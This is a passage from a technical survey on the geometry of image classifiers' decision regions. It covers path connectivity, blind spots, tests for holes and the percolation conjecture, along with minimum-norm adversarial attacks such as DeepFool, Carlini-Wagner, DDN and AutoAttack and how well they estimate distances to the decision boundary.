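|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs | 2.27 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Photograph and adversarial image | 5.82 | 5.99 | 5.19 | 5.30 |

A loss of 2.27 corresponds to a probability of about 10%, and a loss of 5.82 to about 0.3%. The gap is the fairer comparison because many photographs in this larger set did not have a low loss to start from. Subtracting the mean gap from the mean peak gives an average loss of 1.27 for the photograph with the higher loss in each pair, which is more than half the height of the peak. Measured by the gap, the barrier to an adversarial image is about five times as high as the barrier between two photographs. Vrabel and colleagues later used this difference to detect attacks.

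These 10,000 measurements cover only straight lines and do not count completed paths. The evidence for low-loss paths is a set of worked examples, and Vrabel and colleagues found a path in every one. Their results are compatible with those of Fawzi and colleagues, who report paths almost as short as the straight line in all three scenarios. A path can be almost straight and still avoid a high barrier, because moving a point slightly off the line can greatly change the loss.

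### Images of other things inside a region

The search for paths shows that the puma region contains some images that are not of pumas. Other experiments show how many different things a region can contain. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that networks are too sensitive to changes that should not matter, which is why small perturbations fool them, and also too invariant to changes that do matter, which can leave their output the same. An invariance-based adversarial example is an image altered so that a person would give it a different label but the network does not.

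Jacobsen and colleagues constructed such images exactly by building an invertible network, which turns an image of d numbers into d outputs from which one can recover the image. The first 1,000 outputs serve as the logits for ImageNet, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the logits of one image with the remaining outputs of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first, and therefore the same probability for every class. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, comparable to 30.4% for the standard ResNet-18. A gradient-based version of the attack produced similar images for ResNet-152, which is not invertible, but the logits matched only approximately.

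Working back from the logits proves that every region of the invertible network is connected and simply connected, as it does for pyramidal networks. The outputs for which class j has the largest logit form a convex set, and the network's continuous inverse maps this set back to the input space. An image and its altered counterpart differ only in the ignored outputs, so changing those outputs gradually and running the network backwards gives a path between the images along which no logit changes.

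Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found similar paths in ordinary networks. They start from a source image, such as a goose, and move it step by step towards a target image, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" high. Confidence here means the softmax probability of the source class. Let Δ be the difference between the target and the current image, and let g be the gradient of the loss for the source class. Each step moves the image a fraction of the way along

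Δ − (g·Δ / ‖g‖²) g,

which is Δ with its component along g removed. To first order, a move at right angles to the gradient leaves the confidence unchanged. A small additional step against the gradient makes up for losses due to curvature, and the procedure stops if the confidence falls too far below that of the source.

The method works well partly because it rules out only one of the d directions at any one point. In a ReLU network the gradient is constant on each linear piece, so a line that crosses n pieces meets n gradients, and typically d − n independent directions are perpendicular to all of them.

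Balasubramanian and colleagues call the final images blind spots. In their example, a ResNet-50 is highly confident that the blind spot is a goose, while a person sees a terrier. They tested about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five targets each, on a ResNet-50 and on DeiT-S, a transformer. They also tested a version of each network that had undergone adversarial training, in which the network is trained on adversarial examples generated along the way. In the table, the distance is the root-mean-square pixel difference between the blind spot and its target, and the other columns give the average confidence in the source class.

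| Network | Distance to target | At the source | On straight lines to blind spots | Over triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.008 is about two grey levels out of 255. The search can follow a curved route, but confidence also stays high along the straight line from the source to the blind spot. It drops rapidly just past the blind spot on that line. The goose region therefore has a long straight arm that ends very close to the terrier photograph, and similar arms towards every other target tried.

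Balasubramanian and colleagues call this structure star-like, meaning that the set has a central point from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the set. The experiment shows this only for the blind spots, which the search had produced for the purpose, and not for whole regions. But when Balasubramanian and colleagues drew straight lines from 1,000 photographs to images that an ordinary adversarial attack had pushed into the same class, the median confidence fell almost to zero between the two images, in line with the high barriers that Vrabel and colleagues measured.

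The last column of the table again shows that the regions are not convex. It covers triangles whose corners are the source and two of its blind spots. For the ordinary ResNet-50, 51% of the sampled points in these triangles had a confidence within 0.1 of the source's. Widening the tolerance to 0.3 raised this only to 54%, so confidence dropped sharply at most of the remaining points.

A blind spot is also an adversarial example in the usual sense. It differs from the terrier photograph by a small perturbation that changes the label to "goose", and from the goose photograph by a large change that leaves the label the same. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the two kinds of adversarial example can be the same image described from different starting points. The goose region can extend far and still pass within a faint perturbation of a terrier, which makes the distance from the terrier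 to the decision boundary small.

Pushing the boundary away from photographs may not remove the excessive invariance. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist perturbations of limited norm are more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues found more mixed results. Adversarial training left the blind spots farther from their targets in both ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, and in DeiT-S they contained visible traces of the source. The training raised the average confidence over the triangles from 0.56 to 0.83 in ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 in DeiT-S.

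Training a network to keep its label constant over too large a distance can make it too invariant, because some images within that distance may truly belong to another class. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a network that provably labelled 87% of handwritten digits correctly under any l-infinity change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within that limit so that people read them differently, and the network's labels then matched the human labels only 60% of the time.

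## Holes, slices and untrained networks

Searching for paths between points in a region cannot show whether the region has a hole, because a path can go around the hole. For example, three-dimensional space with a straight line removed is connected, but a loop around the line cannot shrink to a point without crossing the line.

The problem remains in higher dimensions. Swaminathan and Akgün consider d-dimensional space with a flat subspace of dimension d − 2 removed, such as the set of inputs whose first two coordinates are both zero. The remaining space is connected, but a loop around the origin in those two coordinates cannot be shrunk to a point without crossing the removed subspace. A class region in an image classifier could have the same kind of hole if another class ran all the way through it like a rod.

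### Filling a loop with a surface

Swaminathan and Akgün test for holes by trying to fill their loops, each of which joins four images by same-label paths. A loop can shrink to a point inside a region exactly when it is the edge of a continuous, disc-shaped surface that stays in the region, though the surface may fold or cross itself. The loop stays fixed while an algorithm builds the surface:

1. Stretch a patch between the four corner images. Each point of the patch is a weighted average of the corners, with weights (1−u)(1−v), u(1−v), (1−u)v and uv for some u and v between 0 and 1.
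2. Check the label on a grid of points in the patch, and accept the patch if every label is right.
3. Otherwise, split the patch into four. New corners on the loop come from the fixed paths, and new corners inside it start as averages of the old ones.
4. If a new interior corner has the wrong label, move it back into the region with a small targeted perturbation.
5. Treat each of the smaller patches in the same way.

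The algorithm accepts a sufficiently small patch without a grid check if its four corners have the right label. The size threshold is a root-mean-square difference of 0.5, where changing every pixel value by one grey level out of 255 counts as 1. The algorithm can split patches up to 14 times in succession. If any patch still fails at that depth, Swaminathan and Akgün count the loop as unresolved, even though the program returns a finished mesh.

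The algorithm filled all 6,000 ImageNet loops, one for each label on each of the six classifiers.

| Classifier | Loops filled | Filled without subdivision | Mean number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 of 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,198 |
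| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| Swin-T | 1,000 of 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

No loop needed more than 10 of the 14 levels. In the three meshes that Swaminathan and Akgün examined closely, the corrections moved no corner by more than a tenth of the threshold, or about 0.05 of a grey level.

The number of patches depends heavily on the choice of loop. For two of the classifiers, Swaminathan and Akgün took the same four images in a different order, which gave 800 more loops. The algorithm also filled all of these, but for about one label in five, the order determined whether the first patch was enough. The differences between classifiers in the table are therefore weak evidence about the shapes of their regions.

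### A region with a known hole

These successes mean little unless the algorithm fails when the region has a hole. As a control, Swaminathan and Akgün built an artificial region that is a flat ring in two coordinates and unrestricted in the other 3,070. For a loop around a hole with a radius of 12 grey levels, 14,732 patches still failed at the maximum depth. A loop to one side of the hole needed only one patch.

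They then shrank the hole. With a radius of 4, 1 or 0.5 grey levels, the loop around it remained unresolved. With a radius of 0.25 or less, the algorithm missed the hole and reported a filling that cannot exist.

Geometry explains why the cut-off falls between 0.25 and 0.5. A small patch can cover the hole undetected only if its corners surround the hole's centre and all lie outside the hole. At least two corners must then be at least √3 times the hole's radius apart. With a threshold of 0.5, this is possible only if the radius is below about 0.29.

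The half grey level is an average over all coordinates. In an image with 150,528 coordinates, it corresponds to an l2 distance of about 194 grey levels, which could all fall on a single coordinate. A hole too small for the test to detect could therefore contain valid images that differ greatly in a few pixels.

The algorithm also checks labels only at sampled points. Swaminathan and Akgün rechecked two of the Swin-T surfaces at 4,225 points each and found the right label at 8,444 of the 8,450 points. The six exceptions were all on one surface, in patches that the algorithm had accepted because of their size. That surface leaves the region in places, although a slightly different surface might stay inside it. In runs with other thresholds, 13 of 588 attempts failed because the algorithm could not move a corner back into the region.

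A loop can only reveal a hole it encircles, and the main test used one loop per label for each classifier. The results are good evidence that loops through four ordinary photographs seldom encircle a hole much wider than the threshold, but they do not prove that any region is simply connected.

### Counting pieces in a slice

*Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts the connected pieces of the regions in a low-dimensional slice of the input space. Two points in the slice are connected if they are joined by a path within the slice along which the label stays the same. The region count is the total number of pieces across all labels.

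A slice consists of all the weighted averages of a few randomly chosen training images. Two images give a line segment and three give a triangle. The network classifies 200 points along a segment, or a 30 by 30 grid of points in two dimensions. Neighbouring points that share a label form a group, and the number of groups is averaged over 100 random slices.

Li and colleagues compared this count with the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error rates on training and test images. They trained three types of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Networks with more pieces had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.98 for each type of network and 0.93 for all three together. Across nine types of network and three datasets it ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and slices of two to five dimensions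 gave similar results.

Higher learning rates and smaller batches produced fewer pieces. Li and colleagues proved an upper bound on the average number of pieces along a segment for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The bound is proportional to the number of training images divided by the learning rate, and it assumes that training has reached a stage where the curvature of the loss is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The bound helps to explain the effect of the learning rate, but it does not explain why there are so few pieces, because it grows with the size of the training set.

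After training, a ResNet18 averaged 3.26 pieces per segment. Two random CIFAR-10 images belong to different classes 90% of the time, so a network that labels both correctly must average at least 1.9 pieces. A segment with three pieces doesn't necessarily repeat a label, since each piece may have a different one.

Even when a label appears twice along a line, its region may be connected. For example, the points in the plane whose distance from the origin is between 1 and 2 and whose height y is at least −0.5 form an upside-down horseshoe, which is connected. The line y = 0 meets it in two separate segments, from x = −2 to −1 and from x = 1 to 2. The segments are connected over the top of the horseshoe, by a path that leaves the line.

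Slices can mislead in other ways. A plane through the centre of a hollow ball shows a ring with a hole, although the shell is simply connected. A slice can also miss a separate piece. High region counts are therefore compatible with the successful searches for paths, because the paths could bend slightly off the straight line.

### The percolation conjecture

Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that connectedness is a general effect of high dimension, present even before training. Their argument relies on percolation theory, which studies random grids. If each cell of an infinite grid is filled independently with probability p, the filled cells form an infinite connected cluster when p is above a critical value. This value is about 0.59 on a two-dimensional square grid and falls roughly in inverse proportion to the dimension, because each cell has more neighbours through which to connect.

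For a network with random weights and a single output between 0 and 1, the argument has five steps:

1. The output changes by at most some constant times the distance that the input moves.
2. For any small tolerance δ, one can therefore divide the input space into cubes so small that the output varies by less than δ within each.
3. Assign each cube to an interval of width δ that contains its outputs. A chain of neighbouring cubes with the same interval then gives a path along which the output stays within δ.
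4. Assume that each cube falls in a given interval with probability p, about equal to δ, independently of the other cubes. Finding a chain is now a percolation problem.
5. Let P be the probability that a cube belongs to the infinite cluster. Counting d neighbours per cube and ignoring closed loops, the cube is left out only if no neighbour connects it, so 1 − P = (1 − pP)^d ≈ e^(−pdP). When pd is large, 1 − P is roughly e^(−pd).

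When p = 0.001, the result depends on the dimension. With 784 coordinates, pd is below 1, so the only solution is P = 0 and there is no infinite cluster. With 3,072 coordinates, P is about 0.945. With 150,528, the chance that a cube is left out of the infinite cluster is below one in 10⁶⁵.

The conjecture is that two inputs with similar outputs almost always have such a path between them, and that the probability of an exception falls exponentially with d. It applies to inputs chosen from a ball of any fixed radius without reference to the weights. It does not cover adversarial examples, because an attacker uses the network to choose them.

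Vrabel and colleagues present this as a proof sketch because they recognise that the independence assumed in step 4 is unrealistic. This assumption conflicts with step 1, because neighbouring cubes in a continuous network must have nearly equal outputs, while independent outputs would often fall in distant intervals. The researchers expect the correlations between nearby outputs to be positive, and argue that this makes paths more likely.

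Positive correlation does not guarantee connected regions in general. For example, a smooth random function can have positively correlated values but depend only on the first coordinate. The inputs where it lies in a narrow interval then form parallel slabs, and adding coordinates never joins them. The argument therefore needs a further condition, such as correlations that decay in every direction.

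A rigorous result of this kind exists for random functions, though not for networks. *Existence of an unbounded nodal hypersurface for smooth Gaussian fields* (Duminil-Copin, Rivera and colleagues, 2021) proves it for smooth Gaussian functions whose correlations are positive and decay rapidly with distance. In three or more dimensions, the set where such a function is zero has an unbounded component that extends through most of the space. In two dimensions, the zero set behaves very differently. The result suggests that something similar could hold for very wide untrained networks, which also behave like Gaussian functions, but their correlations need not decay in this way. The result also doesn't rule out smaller components alongside the unbounded one.

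The sketch covers only random weights. For trained networks, Vrabel and colleagues speculate that training favours functions that change little between similar inputs, which would explain why the paths are almost straight.

### Evidence from untrained networks

To test the conjecture, Vrabel and colleagues used an untrained ResNet18 that takes 32 by 32 pixel images. Starting from noise, they optimised two inputs until the network assigned both to the same class with a loss below 0.0005. The straight line between them had a high loss barrier, but two rounds of correction gave a path of four segments on which the loss stayed below 0.001. This is only one example, and the conjecture requires inputs that are independent of the weights, which these were not. The same optimisation failed to converge on an untrained GoogLeNet, whose inputs have far more coordinates.

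Real photographs are difficult to use for such tests because an untrained network may give nearly all of them the same label. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) proves that the network's design and the preprocessing of the data can cause this. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) explains that the outcome depends on how much the average logit differs between classes and how much each logit varies between inputs. If the first is much larger, the network assigns almost every input to the class with the highest average logit. This bias probably explains why Li and colleagues found only 1.13 pieces per segment before training.

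Swaminathan and Akgün met the same problem with CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. One untrained network gave all 10,000 test images the same label. They therefore shifted each class's logits so that their average over the test images was zero. After this adjustment, two untrained networks had 77 and 75 labels with enough images for the loop test. The table compares them with two trained networks of the same design.

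| | Trained | Untrained, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Loops filled | 2,000 of 2,000 | 877 of 1,520 |
| Median number of patches, by network | 7,960 and 8,482 | 64,564 and 60,690 |
| Share of the first patch with the right label | 0.82 | 0.07 |

The 643 unfilled loops are weak evidence against the percolation conjecture, because the conjecture concerns paths, not holes. Each of the 1,520 loops, including those the algorithm could not fill, consists of four same-label paths. If anything, those paths support the conjecture, and they join real photographs instead of inputs optimised on the network. The support is limited because the ten loops for each label share six images and the adjustment changes the regions.

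The unfilled loops are evidence against the broader idea that high dimension alone makes regions simple. All four networks have 3,072 input coordinates, yet loops were far easier to fill in the trained ones. Some of the difference may come from the adjustment. An unfilled loop may also just need more subdivision, so the experiment doesn't show that the untrained networks' regions have holes.

Masden (2022), in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions*, computed the exact decision boundaries of random ReLU networks with two to four inputs and one output, whose sign gives the label. Each component of such a boundary divides the input space into one more piece, so both regions are connected only if the boundary has at most one component. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which rules out image classifiers.

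The most common result was one unbounded component. Bounded components were rare and became rarer with more inputs. But networks with two hidden layers sometimes had several unbounded components, so untrained networks can have disconnected regions. The largest number of unbounded components rose from 5 with two inputs to 12 with four. These networks show no clear trend towards connectedness, but four inputs are too few to test a conjecture about very high dimensions.

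### Which inputs count

Whether a region is connected also depends on which inputs are allowed. The loop test and the path searches allow every vector of real numbers. Restricting inputs to the box of valid pixel values could split a connected region, as in the example of Beise and colleagues. It could also create a hole, if some loop inside the box can be filled only by surfaces that extend outside it. Or it could make a disconnected region connected, by removing pieces that lie entirely outside the box.

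The restriction probably makes little difference for the loops between photographs. A surface, like a path, can leave the box only because of corrections, and the corrections Swaminathan and Akgün measured were tiny. If inputs must also have whole-number grey levels, as in an ordinary image file, the question no longer makes sense, because such images are isolated points with no continuous path between them.

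The existing experiments provide very little evidence about classification regions within the set of natural images. An average of four photographs looks like a multiple exposure, so the surfaces leave this set almost immediately. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, note that the regions of a perfect classifier have the same pieces and holes as the classes. If the natural images of a class form two separate groups, a perfect classifier must have a disconnected region for that class within this set, whatever its design.

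One would then have to work out the shape of each class from examples. Topologists describe such shapes with Betti numbers. The zeroth Betti number counts connected components, and the later ones count holes of each dimension (*Topology of deep neural networks*, 2020). A common way to estimate them is to link sample points that lie within a chosen distance of each other and see which components and holes persist as that distance grows. For decision boundaries, Ballester and colleagues report that a method with a theoretical guarantee takes too much computation to use in practice, and that versions requiring less computation may need very large samples. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

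## Estimating the boundary distance with attacks

If a network labels an altered image differently from the original, the decision boundary is no farther from the original than the altered image is, whatever the shape of the classification region. An attack is an algorithm that searches for such altered images, and minimum-norm attacks search for the nearest one.

### Why a successful attack gives an upper bound

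The exact distance formula for linear classifiers does not extend to deep networks. Even in a ReLU network, the nearest boundary point may lie in a different linear piece from x, and the network's local behaviour at x does not determine which one. The boundary can also bend towards x in several places, each with its own locally shortest perturbation, which may be much longer than the shortest one overall.

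Checking whether a perturbation r changes the label of an input x is far easier than finding the smallest one that does, because it only requires running the network on x + r. If the label changes, the distance from x to the boundary is at most the norm of r, however the attack found r. A failed attack gives no bound, since the search may have missed a perturbation that changes the label.

Most attacks keep pixels within the permitted range, but the distances they find are still upper bounds on the distance in the full input space. Most experiments count any label other than the true one as a success, so an image the network already misclassifies has distance zero. For a correctly classified image, the distance to the nearest input with a different label is the boundary distance.

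### DeepFool

The DeepFool algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applies the linear formula repeatedly. Let f₀ be the logit of the original label. Starting at x, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each rival class k, compute the gap f₀ − fₖ and the gradient of fₖ − f₀ at the current point.
2. Treat each gap as an affine function with that gradient, which gives every rival a flat boundary. Its l2 distance is the gap divided by the length of the gradient.
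3. Move to the nearest flat boundary by the shortest route, which runs along the gradient.
4. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new point.

The perturbation is the sum of all the steps. For other norms, step 2 uses the dual norm of the gradient instead of its length, and the direction of the move changes to match.

For example, suppose one class occupies the inside of the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4, the other occupies the outside, and we start at (2, 2). The boundary is the set where F(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4 is zero, and the gradient of F is (2x₁, 8x₂). At (2, 2), F is 16 and the gradient is (4, 16), whose squared length is 272. The first step is therefore −(16/272)·(4, 16), or about (−0.24, −0.94).

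| Step | Point | F | Distance from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 2) | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.76, 1.06) | 3.60 | 0.970 |
| 2 | (1.61, 0.70) | 0.55 | 1.359 |
| 3 | (1.57, 0.62) | 0.02 | 1.442 |
| Limit | (1.57, 0.62) | 0 | 1.446 |

The points approach the ellipse but never cross it, because F is convex. Its affine approximation is never larger than F, so each step stops slightly short. To get across, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. Doing this after step 3 gives the point (1.56, 0.60), which is just inside the ellipse and 1.471 from the start.

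The nearest point of the ellipse is (1.39, 0.72), at a distance of about 1.419. Even without the extra 2%, DeepFool's limit is 1.9% farther away. The minimal l2 perturbation must meet a smooth boundary at right angles, but the line from (2, 2) to DeepFool's limit is about 15° off the perpendicular.

The error arises because each step takes the shortest route from the current point, not from (2, 2). The first step covers about two thirds of the distance, in a direction about 12° off the true minimum. The later steps head for the boundary from there. The algorithm stops once F reaches zero, although moving along the ellipse to (1.39, 0.72) would shorten the perturbation.

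With two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method for solving F(x) = 0, which finds a solution but not necessarily the nearest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the algorithm as greedy but believe its results are good approximations of the optimum. It typically needed fewer than three steps. On ImageNet, the average perturbation was 0.27% of the norm of the image for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. The fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, needed 3.5% and 4.7%.

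### Searching along the boundary

Later attacks found much smaller perturbations. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, combined the two aims, a small perturbation and a wrong label, in one quantity to minimise:

‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ).

Here δ is the perturbation, and f is how far the logit of a chosen target class falls below the highest other logit, or zero once the target leads. The constant c sets the balance between keeping δ small and reaching the target class. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the attack writes it as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searches over w, which can take any value.

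In the ellipse example, f is F outside the ellipse and zero inside. For c below about 0.443, the minimum is outside the ellipse, at x₁ = 2/(1 + c), x₂ = 2/(1 + 4c), which is (1.43, 0.77) when c = 0.4. For larger c, the minimum is exactly the nearest boundary point, (1.39, 0.72). The objective includes the size of the perturbation throughout the search, so the point moves along the boundary as long as this shortens δ.

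For a network, a large c causes trouble because gradient descent then moves toward the target class by the easiest route, regardless of the size of the perturbation, and can settle on a poor solution. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a modified binary search to find the smallest c that works. When they compared versions of f, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. They also start gradient descent from several random points near the image, which makes it less likely to end in a bad local minimum.

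The table gives the average l2 perturbation for the two attacks, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For the digits and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's figures are for the easiest target class.

| Images | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.11 | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 |

On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's estimate was at least five times too large, a far bigger error than on the ellipse. An l-infinity attack could make a network assign any chosen label to an ImageNet photograph by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a difference of one grey level.

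The search for c makes the attack slow. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best c for handwritten digits ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, depending on the image. Their own attack, known as DDN, has no such constant. It keeps a current size ε and a current perturbation δ, and updates both at every step:

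- δₖ = δₖ₋₁ + α·g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the correct class at the current image xₖ₋₁;
- εₖ = (1 − γ)εₖ₋₁ if xₖ₋₁ already has a wrong label, and (1 + γ)εₖ₋₁ if it does not;
- xₖ = x + εₖ·δₖ/‖δₖ‖, with any pixel outside the permitted range moved back to its edge.

The first line turns the perturbation towards a wrong label, and the other two set its length. The attack returns the closest misclassified image it finds.

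This rule corrects DeepFool's error on the ellipse. Suppose the attack starts just inside the ellipse at DeepFool's limit, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.01. The gradient step turns the perturbation about 4° towards the correct direction. Shortening it by 1% gives the point (1.48, 0.67), which is 1.431 from (2, 2) and still inside the ellipse. Another 1% reduction gives a length of 1.417, which is less than the true minimum of 1.419, so the point must fall outside the ellipse and the length grows again. From then on, the point moves back and forth across the boundary while the perturbation's direction continues to improve.

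DDN took less than 10 minutes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack took over 35 hours. DDN also found smaller perturbations when any wrong label counted as success.

DDN works only in l2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to the l0, l1 and l-infinity norms. Until the attack finds a misclassified point, it sets ε to the current perturbation's norm plus the linear estimate of the remaining distance, which is the logit gap divided by the dual norm of its gradient. After that, it increases or decreases ε by a fraction that declines over the run, so that the oscillations die down. DDN always rescales the perturbation to norm ε, but this attack only requires the norm to be at most ε, so it can also search smaller perturbations.

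Both attacks can still converge to a local minimum, because searching along one part of the boundary does not reveal a nearer part on the other side of x. Random restarts help, as does targeting several wrong classes in turn, since each class can lead the search to a different part of the boundary.

### The robustness curve

Robust accuracy at size ε is the share of test images that stay correctly classified under every perturbation of norm up to ε. Plotting it against ε gives the robustness curve. A correctly classified image counts towards the curve at ε exactly when its boundary distance is greater than ε, so the curve shows how boundary distances are distributed over the test set.

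Suppose a test set has five images. The network misclassifies one, and the others have boundary distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. Robust accuracy starts at 80%, falls to 60% at 0.2, 40% at 0.3 and 20% at 0.5, and reaches zero at 1.0. The area under this curve is 0.4, which is also the average distance if the misclassified image counts as zero. The two are equal for any test set.

A minimum-norm attack estimates the whole curve in one run, because it returns a distance for every image. An attack with a fixed size limit estimates only one point on the curve and has to be run again for every other size. Either way, the estimated curve cannot lie below the true one, because attacks can overestimate distances but not underestimate them.

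### How close attacks come to the minimum

The true minimum is usually unknown, so one can only compare attacks with each other. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward and backward passes. For every image, they took the size of the smallest perturbation that any attack had found. These distances give the pooled curve, the best available estimate of the true curve.

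Their optimality index compares an attack's curve with the pooled curve. Let ε₀ be the size at which the pooled curve reaches zero, and let B be the accuracy on unaltered images multiplied by ε₀. Let A and A* be the areas, up to ε₀, under the attack's curve and the pooled curve. The index is

(B − A) / (B − A*).

The index equals 1 if the attack matches the pool and 0 if it finds nothing within ε₀. In the five-image example, suppose the pool finds the true distances and a weaker attack finds 0.3, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0. Then B = 0.8, A* = 0.4 and A = 0.48, so the weaker attack's index is 0.32/0.4, or 80%.

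In the l2 norm on CIFAR-10, DDN had an index of 92.9%, and the better of the two DeepFool implementations shown had 40.6%. DeepFool used about a quarter of the allowed passes because it stops as soon as the label changes. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so even the best one misses some perturbations that others find.

Two versions of the same attack could differ as much as two different attacks. For one l1 attack on CIFAR-10, the index was 90.9% with the original code and about 26% with a popular library's version. The library restarted the attack five times by default, which used up the allowed passes before it could try smaller perturbations. On ImageNet in l2, two versions of a related attack had indices of 95.9% and 36.2%, and Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two used different loss functions. A published boundary distance therefore depends on the code as well as on the network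 and the named attack.

### AutoAttack and fixed sizes

The most widely used evaluation method reports robust accuracy at one chosen size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning for each network:

- two versions of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps along the gradient of a loss and moves back inside the size limit, with a different loss in each version;
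- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that moves along the boundary towards the original image;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, uses AutoAttack at standard perturbation sizes, such as 0.5 in l2 and 8/255 in l-infinity for CIFAR-10.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks whose creators had published figures for robust accuracy. AutoAttack gave a lower figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. For the other network, its figure was 0.03 points higher. The published figures were mostly too high, even though many of the researchers had tried to follow guidelines for testing defences.

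Comparing two networks at a single perturbation size can be misleading, because their robustness curves can cross. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used AutoAttack at ten sizes to rank 20 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each network and norm. As the size changed, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the l2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the l-infinity ranking.

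At the standard l2 perturbation size of 0.5, one of the CIFAR-10 networks has a robust accuracy of 70.3% and another has 58.9%, but the second has the higher robust accuracy at larger sizes. To rank networks without choosing a size, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each network's robust accuracy curve by the area under an ideal curve, which uses the largest distance that any of the networks achieves for each image. The second network scores slightly higher on this measure, with 60.4% against 59.5%.

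Since the area under a curve is an average distance, this ranking orders networks by their average estimated boundary distance. It doesn't require choosing a perturbation size, but a network with a large average can still have very small distances for many images. Someone who cares only about faint perturbations would have reason to prefer the first network. The ranking also depends on the norm, and the CIFAR-10 network that ranks first in l-infinity is 16th of 20 in l2.

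### Pooling minimum-norm attacks

Scionis and colleagues also built combinations of minimum-norm attacks as an alternative to AutoAttack. They started with seven attacks, including DDN, Pintor and colleagues' attack, and a new minimum-norm version of projected gradient descent. They added random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes. A greedy procedure divided a fixed number of passes among these runs by repeatedly choosing the addition that raised the optimality index most per extra pass. They chose the combinations using 17 of the 30 networks and tested them on the other 13.

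In l2, a combination with 4,000 passes per image came at least as close to the pooled curve as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 test networks. Its average index was 98.8%, compared with 97.1% for AutoAttack. With 12,000 passes, its average rose to 99.6%. In l1, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 networks with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000 passes. In l-infinity, it matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 networks with 12,000 passes.

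The comparison is biased towards the new combinations. They consist of attacks from the pool that defines the index, so with enough passes they would reach 100% automatically. AutoAttack does not return distances, so Scionis and colleagues estimated its curve by joining ten measured points with straight lines. Where the true curve is convex, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker.

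Robust accuracy at the standard perturbation sizes avoids both problems. In l2, the combinations were at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 test networks, and with 12,000 passes they lowered the estimated robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. For one ImageNet network, the estimate fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. In l-infinity, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average, and the combination matched or beat it on only 5 networks. These results confirm the advantage in l2, but they also show that the pooled curve can miss perturbations that AutoAttack finds. A high index therefore does not mean that an attack is close to the true minimum.

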